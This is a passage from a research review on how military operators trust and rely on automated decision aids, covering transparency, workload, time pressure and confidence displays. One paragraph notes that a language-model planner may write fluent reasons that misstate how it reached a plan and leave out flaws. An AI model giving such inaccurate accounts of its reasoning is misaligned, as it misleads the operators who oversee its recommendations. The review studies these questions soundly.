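The 45% who accepted wrong plans at the lowest level should not all count as automation bias. Participants did not choose a plan before seeing the agent's recommendation, so these were not opportunity trials. Some may have misread the intelligence and would have chosen Plan A even without the recommendation. The agent was also wrong in more than a third of missions, so participants had more reason to keep checking its recommendations than they would with a reliable planner.

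Other Army experiments suggest that more information can also make reliance worse. In one by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city, answered radio messages and watched for threats while an agent recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area, and a third group saw both the reason and the time of the report behind it. Participants who saw the reason but not the time accepted bad advice least often. Adding the time cancelled this benefit. The amount of information made no difference to how often participants rejected good advice.

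Participants had to work out for themselves what a report's age implied, for example that an hour-old report of fog might be out of date. Wright and colleagues thought that the age made the advice ambiguous. The statement about fog and speed in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was easier to use because it specified which part of the plan was in doubt.

Participants in the convoy experiment who saw only the reason made the fewest commission errors, but they also had the lowest trust scores and rated the system less usable than the other two groups did. A service that chose among the three displays by user preference would have rejected the one with the fewest commission errors.

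The results of the remaining experiments in Bhaskara's review are just as mixed. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people understood a robotic squad member best when the display included the robot's predicted outcomes, and adding uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. In one of Wright and colleagues' earlier route-planning experiments, participants used less fuel when they saw the agent's reasons, but the saving was smaller when they also saw predictions. Showing the agent's reasons seems to help fairly often, while the value of adding predictions or uncertainty depends on the task and the form of the display.

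### Good and poor routes in a search for survivors

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) tested advice that people could ignore, whereas the recommendations in the Army experiments were central to the task. The 28 participants used drones to find survivors of a simulated tornado in Houston and deliver food, water and medical supplies. Eleven had served in the military, and five had piloted uncrewed aircraft or operated their sensors.

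Each participant flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight drones over a larger area. The system recommended flight paths, and their quality alternated between good and poor every three minutes without notice. A good path led a drone with supplies to survivors who needed them, while a poor one might take it outside the search area or through smoke. Participants could open each recommendation and inspect the path, or respond without looking. If they didn't look, rejecting dismissed the whole set of paths, and accepting made the system pick one at random.

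Participants read 81.1% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted an unread path from only 23. After reading the recommendations, they accepted good paths much more often than poor ones (means of 0.71 and 0.26), although only about half the participants reported noticing that the quality varied.

When a mission began with poor recommendations, participants later rejected more of the good ones, an average of 2.68 per mission compared with 2.05 when it began with good recommendations, even though the system's advice had improved. In the experiments on the first-failure effect, by contrast, a good early record led people to miss a later error. Some of the rejections may have been sensible, however. The system calculated each path from the drone's position at that moment, and the drone kept moving while the operator decided. If the operator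 accepted, the drone first had to fly back to where the path began. A path that the researchers counted as good could therefore be a poor choice by the time the operator looked at it.

Doubling the number of drones from four to eight did not make participants more willing to accept advice without reading it, and it did not change their trust ratings. They found 91% of the survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. The search area for eight drones was larger but held the same number of survivors, which probably explains some of the difference.

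Each drone did get less attention when participants had eight instead of four. Interactions with each drone fell from about 8.6 per mission, or one every 84 seconds, to about 5.4, or one every 135 seconds. Participants with eight drones used only seven on average to deliver supplies. They seem to have handled the extra load by neglecting drones rather than skipping checks. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low to force a choice between checking the advice and doing other tasks. An operator who had to approve each plan before a vehicle could move would find it harder to leave a drone idle.

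### Automation that changes with the workload

Adaptive automation takes over more of the work when the operator needs help and gives it back later. The software may respond to an event such as an incoming missile, a drop in the operator's performance, physical signs such as heart rate, or a model's prediction that the operator will have too much to do. The aim is to avoid both overload and long periods with nothing to do but watch.

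Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment in which participants identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground robot around obstacles and answered messages. They also had to notice when symbols on a map changed. In one condition, they did all of these tasks themselves. In another, software took over target identification at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

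Participants with either kind of automation later noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than those without it. Participants detected more changes with the adaptive version than with the fixed one, and gave better answers about the relative threat from enemy units. This is good evidence that well-timed help can free a person's attention, but none of these measures shows whether participants caught targets that the software had misidentified. An overloaded operator who hands over target identification has little time to check the results, so adaptive automation may reduce the workload but still let wrong identifications through.

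Timing the help is also a practical problem. Measuring a drop in performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, and by then the crisis may be over. Physical signs change faster, but Cummings and colleagues judged the readings too noisy and too variable between people for operational use at the time. They also mention the opposite approach of switching automation off for a period every hour so that the operator does the task by hand and stays alert. That would suit an operator who has stopped checking a reliable planner, but not one who is already managing the maximum number of vehicles.

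Alternatively, the operator can decide when to use more automation, which researchers call adaptable automation. This makes the system's behaviour easier to predict but gives the operator one more decision to make at a busy time. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to explanations by letting operators of uninhabited vehicles choose how much transparency information they see. As a compromise, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early adaptive systems, except in some immediate responses to protect the crew, should either ask permission before taking over a task or announce that they will do so unless the operator objects. Asking permission takes time but keeps the decision with the operator. An announcement is faster, but the system will also take over if the operator misses it.

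### When the planner pursues a different goal

A planner can calculate correctly and still recommend the wrong plan, because it optimises only the quantities its designers included. If those are speed and sensor coverage, it may send the fastest boat to a target that the commander wants to approach unseen. The operator may then need to reject the plan.

The wrong plans in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues were of this kind, because they conflicted with the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants could have noticed the conflict, since Bhaskara explains that they received four intelligence messages before each mission objective, two of which were relevant. Even so, they accepted the wrong plan in 45% of cases when they saw only the plan, and in 19% when they also saw the reasons and the uncertainty. The reasons probably helped because a list of what the agent had considered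 made it easier to see what it had left out.

Operators can do more than accept or reject such a plan if they can change the planner's goal. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this at MIT in 2012 in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. An objective function is the formula a planner uses to score possible plans. Operators could tell the planner either to pursue one aim at a time or to give equal weight to any combination of aims. With several aims, they were more aware of the situation, had more attention to spare and were more confident, but the missions did not go significantly better. Changing the goal may still be useful when priorities shift during a mission, because correcting it once takes less time than repairing every plan based on it. This works only if the operator notices that the goal is wrong and the planner has a setting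 for what the commander wants.

Explanations may be less useful for catching bad plans from newer planners. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommended plan was wrong. A planner built on a language model can write fluent reasons for a plan, but those reasons may not describe how the model arrived at it and may omit the reason the operator should reject it. The 81% rate of correct rejection is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often operators would reject a bad plan whose explanation was also wrong.

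## Workload and time pressure

Even when the screen shows the reasons for a plan, an officer needs time and attention to read them. Workload is how much else competes for the officer's attention, and time pressure is how soon the answer is due. The two often rise together, but they can differ. An officer with thirty tracks to watch and an hour to report on each has a high workload but little time pressure, while an officer with one track and fifteen seconds to identify it has a low workload but high time pressure. Adding a second officer could reduce the workload but would not extend the deadline.

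Heavy workload and time pressure can each increase reliance on automation, because checking its output takes time. A check delays other work when the workload is heavy, and a short deadline may make checking impossible even for someone with nothing else to do. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) describes research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people verified information less, and used automation more, as verification became more demanding.

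Heavy workload or time pressure can also reduce reliance on an aid. Reading the aid's output and deciding whether to believe it takes effort, so a busy person may ignore it. Daly, drawing on Weick, adds that strain makes people drop what they have learned recently and fall back on older, simpler habits. An officer who identified aircraft by hand for years and received the software last month has the habit of working by hand, while one trained on the software may have the habit of accepting its advice.

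### A warning that someone had attacked the software

Daly, a US Air Force captain, tested the effect of workload in an experiment at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The 40 participants were officers studying there and cadets from a university officer-training programme. Each played a weapons director aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs fighters. They had to send the aircraft under their control against attackers near Malta, and software recommended which aircraft to send where. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a menu command accepted all current recommendations at once.

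Half the participants had more aircraft to direct and more attackers to face, which raised the task load by a factor of about 2.5. At each level of load, half the participants were also falsely told in their briefing that an information attack had shut the software down for a time, and that its recommendations were now about 15% less effective and reliable. Daly had wanted to manipulate the data during the simulation, but the computers were not powerful enough, so only the briefing differed.

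The table shows the average results for the four groups of ten. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Workload | Warning of an attack | Recommendations accepted | Trust before the briefing | Trust after the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 82% | 4.99 | 4.72 |
| High | No | 84% | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Low | Yes | 42% | 5.29 | 3.54 |
| High | Yes | 62% | 4.93 | 3.38 |

Workload made almost no difference without the warning. With the warning, participants trusted the software much less and accepted far fewer of its recommendations, but the acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher among those with a high workload, even though they trusted the software no more than the others did. Daly concluded that a high workload weakens the link between trust and use.

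The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The warning reduced acceptance by 41 points under a low workload and by 22 points under a high one. Daly compared the groups in pairs but did not test whether these two reductions differed. A direct test, calculated from the means and standard errors in the thesis, gives t = 1.98, just short of the 2.03 needed for significance at the 5% level. The effect is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating with more people.

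The extra acceptance was not necessarily automation bias. A participant who believed the briefing could reasonably think that a slightly degraded recommendation was better than leaving an attacker unopposed. The attack was fictional and nobody received corrupted recommendations, so the less busy participants may have been the ones who made the mistake, by rejecting good advice. It also means the acceptance rates cannot show whether participants would have detected corrupted recommendations. The measure did not distinguish recommendations that participants had studied from those they accepted unread through the menu.

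Daly's experiment does not separate workload from time pressure either. Each recommendation stayed open for a limited time, so participants with more aircraft also had less time for each decision.

An earlier experiment by Fields, which Daly describes, suggests another way that workload can prevent checking. Participants could contact a second source if they suspected that someone had tampered with their information. Suspecting an attack did not change how much they relied on the system, and some said they had been too busy to contact the source or had forgotten that they could. Making the check quicker may not help people who forget about it, because they have not weighed the effort of checking against its benefit.

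Daly concluded that even a rumour of an attack on an enemy's software could slow the enemy down by making operators distrust it. A real attack that corrupted the software's recommendations could do more damage when operators were busy, because they would accept more of them. For defence, Daly suggested adding staff when the software is in doubt, which would reduce each person's workload when checking matters most.

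### Choosing a route for a convoy

In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) cite a 2004 article by Biros, Daly and Gunsch on task load and the detection of deception as finding that people rely more on automation when their workload is higher. Their own experiment, also described in *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), seems to suggest the opposite.

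In one experiment, 126 undergraduates had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map marked enemy territory and the sites of past roadside bombs, which together favoured one route. An intelligence officer recommended a different one in a 30-second video. Each participant made one choice and then rated the workload, the risk and their trust in each source.

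Participants who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Among people equally inclined to trust in general, a workload rating one standard deviation higher went with a trust rating 0.23 standard deviations lower. But participants' choices of route did not vary reliably with workload, and they did not follow the officer significantly more often than the map.

These results do not contradict Daly's, because Daly found an increase in use, while Pearson and colleagues found a decrease in a rating. Daly's own trust ratings did not rise reliably with workload. The tasks also differed in how much effort people saved by following the machine. In the AWACS simulation, accepting a recommendation saved several clicks. In the convoy task, choosing the map's route took no less effort than choosing the officer's, and participants had to interpret the map first. Pearson and colleagues suggest that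 judging whether to trust the map may not have seemed worth the effort. If so, a heavy workload should increase the use of aids that save effort and reduce the use of aids that require it.

The link between workload and distrust is uncertain. Pearson and colleagues did not vary the workload, so they cannot show that it caused the distrust. Distrusting the map may instead have made people work harder to reach a decision. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, cite research in which people reported a higher workload as their trust in unreliable automation fell. Pearson and colleagues' workload questionnaire also had low internal consistency (0.49, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for their trust scales), perhaps because it asked about physical effort in a task that needed only a mouse and keyboard.

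Pearson and colleagues took the convoy task from *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), which varied the danger of the routes rather than the workload. The 40 participants in that earlier experiment relied less on the human adviser when the risk was high, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Yet their stated intentions to rely on the two sources did not differ. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, participants who perceived more risk reported more trust in the officer, so the two experiments again differed in whether the effect appeared in choices or ratings. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human adviser in the earlier experiment was consistent across scenarios. Any inconsistency could have affected how much participants relied on him.

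### Stated trust and actual use among Army aviators

Undergraduates who make a single choice may not behave like people who use automation at work. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes and colleagues tested 17 active-duty aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources, all at the same time on a computer. They could switch on automation for any of these four tasks whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested it when their performance fell below a threshold. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation.

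The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in the system after each trial. Neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. The general rating did predict the post-trial ratings.

The type of task better predicted whether aviators would use the automation. They switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. The first two tasks need continual adjustment, so automating them saves more work.

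Aviators gave higher workload ratings on average when they followed a prompt (20.8) than when they did not (15.9). This fits Daly's finding that busy people take help they might otherwise refuse. However, the prompts appeared when performance dropped, so aviators who were struggling may have had more chances to follow one.

The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. The experimenters varied reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which a busy person could easily miss in five minutes. In either case, the aviators' use was poorly calibrated to the system's reliability.

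The experiment also varied the order of easy and hard periods, again without a significant effect on use. This is weak evidence about workload because both orders mixed light and heavy periods. The load levels ran 3-9-6-9-3 in one order (average 6) and 9-3-9-6-9 in the other (average 7.2).

Aviators who used the automation more scored higher on the task, by about one point for each additional 10% of use. They did not rate their workload lower, perhaps because they continued to monitor the tasks they had handed over. If so, they avoided complacency. But a service that introduces automation to free its officers' attention for checking may find that supervising the automation takes up much of the attention it frees.

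Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a link between trust and use, because a correlation between their general trust and average use would need to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Daly found a correlation of 0.68, but the warning in that experiment had lowered both trust and use in half the participants, which would produce a correlation by itself. Without such a warning, differences in people's stated trust may predict very little about their use. The aviators also handed over tasks rather than judging recommendations, so their experiment did not measure commission errors.

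### Shorter deadlines

Few experiments with military participants seem to have varied the deadline. Kahn and colleagues imposed limits of seven and ten seconds at West Point, but measuring the effect of time pressure requires comparison with a longer limit. The missile simulation described by Cummings and colleagues varied how quickly targets appeared, but the reported results covered performance and awareness, not reliance on advice. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from civilian tasks.

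*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* concerns decisions like those at passport control, where an officer may have 40 to 70 seconds for each traveller. As the title states, people relied more on the automated system when they had less time. This may be sensible, because people's own judgement also gets worse when they are rushed. In earlier research that the paper reviews, people who saw faces for 0.2 seconds were right about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% when they had two seconds or no limit. If an aid were right 80% of the time, people would be more accurate than the aid when they had two seconds but less accurate when they had 0.2 seconds, so relying on it more under the shorter limit would be good calibration.

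Time pressure can increase reliance on AI advice by only a small amount. In a pathology task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured how closely people's estimates followed an AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (complete alignment). The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, across 280 estimates in each condition. People's confidence in their estimates hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. If officers react the same way, a commander could not tell from their confidence that a deadline had made them rely more on the software.

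Time pressure can also make people worse at choosing which advice to follow. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that it lowered accuracy and both of the rates measured in opportunity trials: participants kept fewer of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and switched less often to advice that was right. The paper attributes this to stress, which led people to rely more on the AI. But greater reliance alone would have made them switch to right advice more often. The fall in both rates suggests that participants became less able to tell good advice from bad (the discrimination loss in Guo and colleagues' method), which a warning to trust the aid less would not fix.

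The same paper compares time pressure with the threat of losing money. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy and use of the advice were somewhat worse. An officer in combat may face high stakes and a short deadline together, without the extra time these participants took.

An aid may not help even when people rely on it more under time pressure. Rice and Keller found that time pressure improved performance when people had an automated diagnostic aid. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* did not reproduce this benefit. High time pressure made people faster but worse at detecting targets, and a moderately reliable aid did not make up for the loss. The paper links this to earlier evidence that such aids add little, and can do harm, when people already do the task very well. An experienced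 air-defence crew may already perform that well, so a service cannot assume that a moderately reliable aid will compensate when the deadline is too short for the crew's own checks.

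## Showing the operator how sure or how reliable the machine is

If the display showed which recommendations were doubtful, an officer without time to check them all could check only those. A display can offer three kinds of information for this purpose. Average reliability is the share of an aid's past outputs that were right, for example 80% of its aircraft identifications. Confidence is the probability the software assigns to its current answer, such as a 95% chance that this aircraft is hostile. Reasons are the evidence behind the answer, such as a missing transponder signal and a speed typical of a bomber.

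The aid's average reliability is the same number for every aircraft, so an officer can use it to decide how much to rely on the aid overall, but not which identifications to check. If the aid shows its confidence in each identification, the officer can find the weak ones, provided the confidence is accurate. If it gives its reasons, as in the agent-transparency experiments with planners, the officer can look for the mistake itself, but reasons take longer to read.

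A confidence figure also doesn't show why confidence is low. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* points out that evidence about distant targets is often sparse, and argues that an identification aid must convey ambiguity and ignorance as well as uncertainty. A display of "50% hostile" could mean that two sensors contradict each other, in which case the officer should find out which one is at fault, or that no sensor has seen anything useful, in which case the officer should wait for more data.

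### When to accept the aid's answer

Suppose an officer and an aid disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, so exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the aid's chance of being right in this case and *h* the officer's. If their errors are independent, the chance that the aid is right and the officer wrong is *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance of the reverse is *h*(1 − *a*). The first is larger exactly when *a* is larger than *h*, so that is when a well-calibrated officer accepts the aid's answer.

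The officer can use this rule to decide which answer to believe, but the decision to fire also depends on how bad each possible error would be. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one pass, the officer should fire only when the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 90%.

An officer can follow the rule perfectly and still do badly if the aid's displayed confidence is too high. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes how to simulate such an aid. The experimenters display a confidence picked at random between 50% and 95%. They then pick the aid's real chance of being right from the range between 50% and the displayed figure, favoring values near the displayed figure. On average, an answer displayed at 80% confidence is right 70% of the time.

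The table applies this recipe to an invented officer who is right in 75% of cases without help.

| Displayed confidence | Aid is really right in | What the rule says, going by the display | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | Keep own answer | Keep own answer |
| 70% | 63% | Keep own answer | Keep own answer |
| 80% | 70% | Accept | Keep own answer |
| 90% | 77% | Accept | Accept |

Over the whole range of displayed confidence, this officer would be right in 74.3% of cases, slightly less often than without the aid. If the display were accurate, so that answers shown at 80% were right 80% of the time, the officer would be right in 79.4% of cases. Most of that difference arises because the overconfident aid is also less accurate. The display alone accounts for about one percentage point, since an officer who knew to accept only answers displayed above 87.5% would be right in 75.4%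 of cases. Still, someone who reviewed this officer's mistakes might blame automation bias and recommend training in scepticism, when the fault lies in the displayed confidence.

### Learning to discount an overconfident display

People can correct for an overconfident display if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each with an AI that stated which colour of dot was most numerous in a brief animation. Participants saw the AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and received feedback after every trial. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

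With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% early on to 19% by the end. When the experimenters reversed the scale so that low confidence meant a right answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

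Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret a confidence figure with a formula in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

perceived log-odds = baseline trust + sensitivity × displayed log-odds

Someone who took every figure at face value would have a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Participants started with an average baseline of about 0.60 and an average sensitivity of about 0.69, so they treated a displayed 50% as 65% and a displayed 30% as roughly even odds. After each verdict, they adjusted both numbers in proportion to their error.

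Officers in a headquarters rarely get prompt feedback on 50 machine judgments in a row. Exercises can provide it, but the officers then learn to correct for one version of the software in one setting. If an update fixed the machine's overconfidence, a crew trained on the old version would go on discounting confidence figures that had become accurate.

### Telling soldiers what "unknown" means

A rifle-mounted identification device sends a laser query to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. If the transponder replies, the target is a friend. If nothing comes back, the device reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

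The chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on who is nearby as well as on the device. Suppose a soldier on one patrol meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and a fifth of the friends' transponders fail. The device reports "unknown" 60 times, and 50 of those targets (83%) are enemies. On a second patrol, with 10 enemies, 90 friends and the same failure rate, it reports "unknown" 28 times, and 10 of those targets (36%) are enemies. Civilians would lower both percentages. A soldier who learned on the first patrol to fire at unknowns would shoot many friends on the second.

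Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian defence research on such devices, including an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. They measured reliance by how often participants fired at enemies and how often they fired at friends. Signal detection theory uses these two rates to calculate a person's sensitivity (ability to tell enemies from friends) and response bias (general readiness to fire). When the experimenters fix the proportion of enemies and the penalty for each error, they can calculate the best possible response bias for a given device. Comparing this with a participant's actual bias shows whether that person relies on the device too much or too little.

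Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability themselves, but they trusted and relied on it appropriately once the experimenters told them the true figure. This is an unusually easy remedy for an armed service to adopt, but it only works if someone knows the true figure, which can change considerably from one patrol to the next, as the example above shows.

In the same experiment, belief in the device's reliability correlated with trust, and trust correlated with reliance, but belief and reliance were only weakly related. Bryant takes this as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. That is possible, because two moderate correlations in a chain produce a weak one overall (0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.25). But the link between trust and reliance is less dependable than this experiment suggests, because in Ranes and colleagues' study, Army aviators' stated trust did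 not predict their use of automation.

### When equal reliability has different meanings

A single reliability figure can hide which kind of error an aid makes. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people from a university look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right in 83% of images at both settings, but one setting gave twice as many false alarms and fewer than half as many misses as the other. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers of errors the researchers planted.

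| Setting | A rectangle is right in | No rectangle is right in |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 79% | 88% |

Half the participants learned the aid's false-alarm rate before each block of trials. They trusted the aid more than the others did, but their trust did not differ between the two rates, and they did not detect mines any better. Their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same at both rates, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms.

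Participants had little to gain from the aid. After practice, they were right about 84% of images without it and 81% or 82% with it. The briefing was also misleading. It gave the false-alarm rate as 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those were the rates among images without a mine. Among all images, the rates were half as high.

At sea, the figures would change far more than that. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, about 6% of the rectangles would be correct at the setting with fewer false alarms, and about 4% at the other setting. An operator who had heard that the aid was 83% reliable would be surprised at how often it marked rocks, and might start ignoring the rectangles. For this kind of aid, a more useful figure is the share of alerts that are correct in the waters where the crew is working.

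### Confidence that changes during the task

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

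Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for displaying confidence, because the participants were professionals and the benefit appeared in how they flew as well as in their ratings. Both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment does not show how either would compare with pilots who had none.

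Part of the benefit also depended on pilots being able to correct a wrong first response. A pilot whose first response fails can feel the aircraft behave wrongly and try something else, and low confidence on the display makes switching easier. An air-defence officer who has launched a missile can seldom correct the mistake, so the display would have to influence the decision before launch.

Where the figure appears also matters. In another experiment that Bryant describes, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways of showing soldiers how reliable an identification device's feedback was. Participants distinguished enemies from friends better when a graphical symbol faded as reliability fell. They relied on the device more appropriately when the identification and its reliability appeared together than when they had to look in two places. This fits Wickens's account of attention, in which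 people look less often at anything that takes effort to find.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Explanations can do harm when they make a user more forgiving of a machine's errors without making those errors easier to spot. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

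The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing an aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable ones. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when its accuracy did not justify doing so.

The explanation corrected algorithm aversion when the aid was reliable but encouraged automation bias when it was unreliable. It raised trust in general without helping people distinguish good aids from bad ones, a failure of what Lee and See call resolution. For instance, knowing that shadows can confuse an aid is useful only if people then check the slide for shadows, because otherwise it just makes each mistake seem excusable.

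Explanations of individual answers raise a similar problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 49.8% before it and 48.8% after. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was as accurate on these problems, accepting every prediction would have raised their accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Reasons helped more with Mercado and colleagues' planner, perhaps because they pointed to facts that participants could compare with intelligence reports. A later section describes an Israeli study of explanations for targeting advice.

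### Less effort when the AI looks confident

An accurate confidence display should change how much effort people put into checking answers, since they have less to gain from checking one that is 98% likely to be right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this with 1,501 people who each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, according to the language model GPT-4o, and could search the internet. They earned money for accuracy. The experimenters explained that the probabilities were calibrated and tested whether participants had understood.

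Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed probability of truth was 100% than when it was 50%. But they overruled the AI too often when its confidence was high. When the displayed probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had accepted the AI's answer. They improved on the AI's answers only between those two values. At 50%, where the AI's answer was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

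These two findings are compatible, because a person can spend less time on a statement and still prefer their own opinion of it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the excessive overruling almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly reports that each additional point of confidence in a person's first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. The acceptance rule compares the machine's probability of being right with the person's own, and a display of the machine's confidence can correct only the person's estimate of the first. An officer who is 75% accurate but feels 95% sure will reject good advice even if the software states its confidence well.

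From the first experiment, Agarwal and colleagues predicted how accurate people would be under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's assessment | 67.3% |
| People see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% |
| People see the exact probability | 73.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without help | 74.8% |
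| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested all five, and accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of each prediction. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 73.3% accuracy, almost the same as people achieved when they saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves.

The most useful result for a command post may be that three levels of confidence worked about as well as exact percentages, because an officer can take in three levels at a glance. However, all the displays used numbers, so the experiment does not show that red, yellow and green lights would work as well. Kahn and colleagues' cadets saw an even simpler display, which labeled confidence as high or low. A later section covers their response.

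The best arrangements left people out of the cases where the AI was confident. A service that requires a human decision on every strike can't adopt them, and the risk that an AI is overconfident is a reason not to want to. Because the probabilities in this experiment were accurate, the AI's confident answers were wrong only as often as the display implied, which was still about one time in five. An overconfident aid would be wrong more often than its display implied, and people who spent less time on the cases where it was confident would be less likely to catch the errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants' reduced effort made their own information only slightly less precise, but these participants were right to trust the display.

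### Whether a language model's confidence is accurate enough to display

Li and Steyvers, citing research published between 2017 and 2023, describe neural networks and large language models as particularly prone to overconfidence. The models in that research are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But a military buyer shouldn't assume that a language model's confidence percentage matches how often it is right, and even Agarwal and colleagues did not show participants GPT-4o's raw figures.

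The researchers asked the model whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. They calculated a raw score by dividing the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If the model assigned 72% to "true", 24% to "false" and the rest to other words, the raw score would be 72 / 96 = 75%. They sorted the scores into 200 narrow bands and counted how many statements in each band were true. If only 66% of the statements with scores near 75% had been true, the display would have shown 66% instead of 75%.

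This procedure can make almost any model's scores usable, however overconfident they are, but it needs many past cases with known answers. The researchers had 41,969 statements, or about 210 per band, and the margin of error for a band in which 80% of statements are true is still about five percentage points either way.

A service might collect enough verified cases to calibrate the machine's confidence on a narrow, repetitive question, such as whether an image shows a tank. That calibration would hold as long as new images resembled the old ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate when the cases change slowly. But an enemy who starts using decoys changes them quickly and on purpose, so the displayed confidence could be badly wrong when the crew most needs it.

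Confidence in a course of action is even harder to score, because a plan several paragraphs long has no single word whose probability could serve as the score. The model can write "80% confident" beneath the plan, but it generates that figure as text, and the figure's accuracy is unknown until someone has compared many such figures with results. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* warns that a fluent explanation can make advice seem credible even when the reasoning is weak, and a precise percentage might have the same effect. To test the figure, a headquarters would need to know how often plans rated at 80% succeed. But it carries out only the plans that commanders choose, usually after changing them, and never learns what would have happened with the others.

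## Rejecting and accepting machine advice on lethal targets

When software recommends a strike, an officer who approves it without checking may kill civilians because of a machine's error. Many legal scholars expect officers to approve strikes without checking, which critics call rubber-stamping. Experiments in which people approve or refuse simulated killings have produced conflicting results. Israeli military personnel were reluctant to act on a machine's advice, while civilians in a drone simulation usually deferred to it. Australian cadets seemed to ignore it.

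### Reports from Gaza and the legal argument

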